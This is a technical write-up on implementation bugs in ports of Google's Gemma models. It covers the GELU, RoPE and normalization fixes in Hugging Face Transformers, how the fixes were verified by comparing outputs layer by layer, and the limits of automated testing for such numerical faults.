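Han's second pull request, number 29402, covered GELU, normalization and the embedding scale, and took longer. Hugging Face credited Han with the RoPE change in the notes for *Release v4.39.0* (2024), published on 21 March, but didn't list 29402 there. The next minor version, *v4.40.0*, followed on 18 April, so most users probably received the second set of fixes then or in a patch shortly before. Until that point, an up-to-date copy of Transformers had the corrected RoPE but still used the exact GELU.

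Other software has since adopted Gemma's order of operations in RMSNorm. Modular, a company that makes its own software for running models, documents it on its *GemmaRMSNorm* page much as vLLM does.

The Transformers library was also one cause of missing BOS tokens. Gemma's tokenizer adds the token by default, but the library's text-generation pipeline, which tokenizes a prompt, runs the model and decodes the result in one call, left it out for some models. Hugging Face changed this in version 4.43 and wrote in *pypi transformers 4.43.0* that the omission had hurt those models' performance. The example script there uses Gemma 2. This statement is useful support for item 1 because it comes from the library's own maintainers, though they gave no figures.

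### The hidden_activation setting

Correcting GELU was awkward because the mistake was also in the configuration files that accompany Gemma's weights. The `hidden_act` setting determines which activation function Transformers uses, and in Gemma's files it was set to the exact GELU. By March, people had copied and fine-tuned the model, and their copies had the same setting. Hugging Face could correct the original files but not all the copies. If the library ignored the setting, users could no longer choose the exact form, even for a model fine-tuned with it.

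The solution was a second setting, `hidden_activation`, which overrides the first. If it is missing, the library uses the tanh approximation.

| Old setting, `hidden_act` | New setting, `hidden_activation` | Function used |
|---|---|---|
| Exact GELU | Missing | Tanh approximation |
| Tanh approximation | Missing | Tanh approximation |
| Either | Exact GELU | Exact GELU |

The library also printed a warning when the new setting was missing. According to the message, which also appears in the Gemma code of the JAX library EasyDeL, the activation function "should be approximate GeLU and not exact GeLU", and anyone who wants the older behaviour should edit the configuration. The warning matters because an update could slightly change how an existing fine-tuned model behaves, even though its weights are the same.

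The first version of the warning confused at least one developer, who had already changed `hidden_act` to the tanh form. The library still printed the warning, which called the tanh form "legacy", because the library only checked whether the new setting was present. In *Gemma: update activation warning*, the developer reworded the message and made the library fill in the missing setting. Hugging Face's documentation now describes `hidden_act` as a legacy setting, and both settings lead to the tanh approximation by default.

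### Google's response

Google had two ports to correct, one in PyTorch and one in Keras. By 6 March the brothers had sent a pull request about GELU to the PyTorch repository, and their list identified the line in Keras that rounded the positions. It is unclear whether Google merged the pull request, or when the Keras developers changed their line. Google's *Issues*, a list of open problems in the PyTorch repository that runs to 4 April, has 16 entries, none of which mentions GELU or rounding in its title. This is weak evidence either way, because GitHub lists pull requests separately and removes issues from the open list once they are closed.

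A public statement by the Gemma team about the eight faults is also hard to find. Google's page for Gemma 1.1 mentions an effort to stop replies from always opening with "Sure", but that changed the trained model rather than correcting any of the programs on Han's list.

There is more evidence for the next generation, Gemma 2. In *2x faster Gemma 2 finetuning + 63% less VRAM* (3 July 2024), the Han brothers wrote that they had worked with the Gemma and Hugging Face teams "to fix some minor bugs". They had also sent two fixes to Google's PyTorch code for Gemma 2 in pull request 67. According to the brothers, programmers still had to follow the earlier Gemma corrections and choose carefully where to convert numbers to higher or lower precision. They attributed the new faults mainly to differences between mixed-precision training on Google's TPUs and on GPUs, the graphics chips most outsiders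 use.

This is Unsloth's account alone, and a friendly working relationship with Google is good publicity for a small company. Still, it suggests that Google's engineers were in contact with the brothers by then, and that the first round of corrections had not stopped similar faults from getting into Google's PyTorch code four months later.

### The layer-by-layer error graph

To test the fixes, Han gave a port and the reference implementation the same weights and the same input, then compared their vectors after each layer. If a port's vector contains the numbers pᵢ and the reference's contains rᵢ, the graph shows

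log √(Σ(pᵢ − rᵢ)²).

The square root is the L2 distance, which extends ordinary straight-line distance to thousands of dimensions. Suppose every one of 2,048 numbers is off by 0.01. The distance is 0.01 × √2048, or about 0.45, and its base-10 logarithm is −0.34. If a fix reduces every error to 0.001, the logarithm falls to −1.34. Each further tenfold improvement lowers the line by another 1, so a good port's line keeps falling below zero and doesn't settle there. (Han didn't specify the base of his logarithm, but this affects only the scale.)

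The graph has one line for each combination of fixes and covers 18 layers, which means it shows the smaller Gemma model. Rounding the embedding scale has much less effect there than in the larger one, so the graph is little help in judging the third item on the list.

The float32 RoPE fix produced the largest drop, as the relative sizes of the errors would suggest.

The lines also rise and fall from layer to layer. When an audience member asked about this, Han guessed that Google had trained some layers better than others. At least some of the rises may have a simpler explanation. Each layer adds its result to a running vector, which tends to grow, and the same percentage error is a greater distance in a longer vector. Han plotted the raw distance and did not divide by the length of the reference vector, which would correct for this.

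Han drew the full set of fixes as a black line and the RoPE fix with the exact GELU as a blue line. The blue line came closer to the reference in places. Matching DeepMind's code is a good reason to choose the full set, as Han did, but it doesn't explain why the blue line was sometimes closer. If the port otherwise matched DeepMind's code exactly, using the exact GELU, which is the wrong one, should have moved it further from the reference.

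One possibility is that another difference remained and had partly cancelled the GELU error. For example, if that difference made a number 3 units too large and the exact GELU made it 2 units too small, the port would be off by 1, and correcting only GELU would increase the error to 3. Item 6 shows how small such a difference can be. The other possibility is rounding noise. JAX and PyTorch can add the same long list of numbers in a different order, and in bfloat16 this may change the totals by more than the choice of GELU does.

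Running both programs entirely in float32 would help separate these explanations. There would be far less noise, so if the blue line stayed below the black one, a real difference would remain. Han compared number formats at the workshop, and differences that were clear in float32 were harder to see in the 16-bit formats. Noise is therefore a plausible cause of the crossing lines, but this doesn't rule out a remaining fault.

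### What the fixes did for test scores

The graph measures how closely two programs agree. Perfect agreement would guarantee that users get the same answers, but it is much less clear how a given distance between the programs would affect those answers. When a program always picks the highest-scoring token, an error changes the text only if it puts a different token first. A token that leads by 2 points will stay first if each score is off by 0.5, but one that leads by 0.1 may not. Once a token changes, it becomes part of the input for all later ones.

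Developers usually test a new kernel, a small program that carries out a single operation on a graphics chip, by checking that its output is close to a reference. GeometricAGI's *kernel swapping performance* (2026) warns that small deviations, for instance in RMSNorm, can accumulate over many layers until the model produces different tokens and gets different benchmark scores. Han's graph tracks the error through all the layers, which a test of one kernel doesn't do, but it doesn't show the effect on benchmark scores.

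The only anecdote about scores comes from an audience member at the 2024 workshop who had fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter Gemma before the fixes. He told Han that his model had surprised him by being usable when everyone else's was not. He said that after the fixes, without any retraining, it became one of the highest-ranked models of its size on a public leaderboard. When he asked why, Han said he didn't know, and that any of the fixes, or all of them together, could be responsible.

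The story is plausible because fine-tuning is brief compared with Google's original training, so the weights could still work better with the corrected program. But it is poor evidence that the fixes helped, because the man gave no scores from before and after, and a rank can also improve when competitors leave or the leaderboard's operators update other software.

A simple controlled test would have been to run one Gemma checkpoint on the same questions in versions of Transformers from before and after the fixes, including questions with long texts, where the RoPE fix matters most. No such comparison for the first Gemma seems to have been published. In the closest report on Google's issue list, from 23 March, a user complained of being unable to reproduce Gemma's results on MATH, a set of competition problems. Google marked the issue as waiting for an internal team. The port could have been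 the cause, but differences in prompt wording or grading are just as likely.

Unsloth's work on Gemma 2 was closer to a proper experiment. That model uses softcapping, which smoothly limits how large certain scores can get, both in attention and in the final logits. FlashAttention, a popular program for computing attention quickly, didn't support softcapping at the time, so developers had a reason to leave it out. The brothers tried all four combinations of including and omitting the two kinds on the 27-billion-parameter version and found that it needed both. In the 9-billion version, leaving out attention softcapping affected the loss only somewhat. Because they varied each kind separately and measured the loss, they could tell which omission raised it. They were testing a missing function rather than the rounding faults in the first Gemma, but the same design would have suited those too.

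### Whether a program could find such faults

Han doubted that anyone could automate the search for these bugs. Comparing outputs is easy to automate, and GeometricAGI describes it as standard practice for kernels, but an ordinary test could easily have missed the faults in Gemma. The two forms of GELU always differ by less than 0.0005, so a test that allows differences of 0.001 accepts either. Bfloat16 represents positions up to 256 exactly, so a test with a 100-token text can't detect the rounding in Keras. A programmer has to suspect such a fault before writing a test that would reveal it.

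Some faults can be found without a reference implementation. A model's answer to a prompt shouldn't depend on which other prompts are processed with it, even though programs usually add padding tokens to the shorter prompts in a group. *Bug Report*, a Hugging Face post about Gemma 4, includes a script that compares the model's scores for a prompt run alone with its scores in another arrangement. The script prints the largest and average differences and reports whether the top token changed. Large differences point to a bug, regardless of how Google trained the model. However, the script would not detect the wrong GELU, which would be equally wrong in both runs.

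*Gemma 4 12B Unified (encoder-free audio)* (2026), by a developer called frandagostino, describes a more thorough audit. After porting Gemma 4 to Swift, a programming language for Apple devices, the developer found that the model stopped understanding speech that came late in the input. In a short Spanish recording, the speaker said their lucky number was seventeen. The model understood the recording when it was placed about 320 or 400 tokens into the input, but not at 560 or 800.

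The developer, frandagostino, first suspected the port and compared it line by line with Hugging Face's and DeepMind's code, including the attention rules, position numbers and RoPE, but found no differences. An image at about 800 tokens caused no trouble, and two smaller Gemma 4 models with a separate audio component processed the recording correctly at every position. These results make a general fault in the port's handling of positions unlikely, but they don't rule out a mistake specific to audio. The developer had also compressed the weights to 4 bits and had no practical way to run the official Python version, so unlike Han, he or she compared the code but not the numbers it produced.

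In another experiment, the developer let audio tokens attend to later audio tokens as well as earlier ones, which neither reference does. The model then understood much more of the late recordings but also began to produce stray control tokens. The developer treated the result as a clue to the cause, not as a fix. Han faced a similar choice with the blue line, where departing from the reference also improved one measurement.

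Most of this audit could run without a person. The recordings, positions and controls are fixed, the model gives the same answer every time, and Han's reasoning doesn't rule out having a program compare two implementations. His objection that a tool can't know what Google did in training still holds where the published code doesn't settle the question. The developer ended up with such a question, asking whether the recordings in Gemma 4's training data had always come near the start of the input. Someone replied on the page and asked for the test program and the transcripts.
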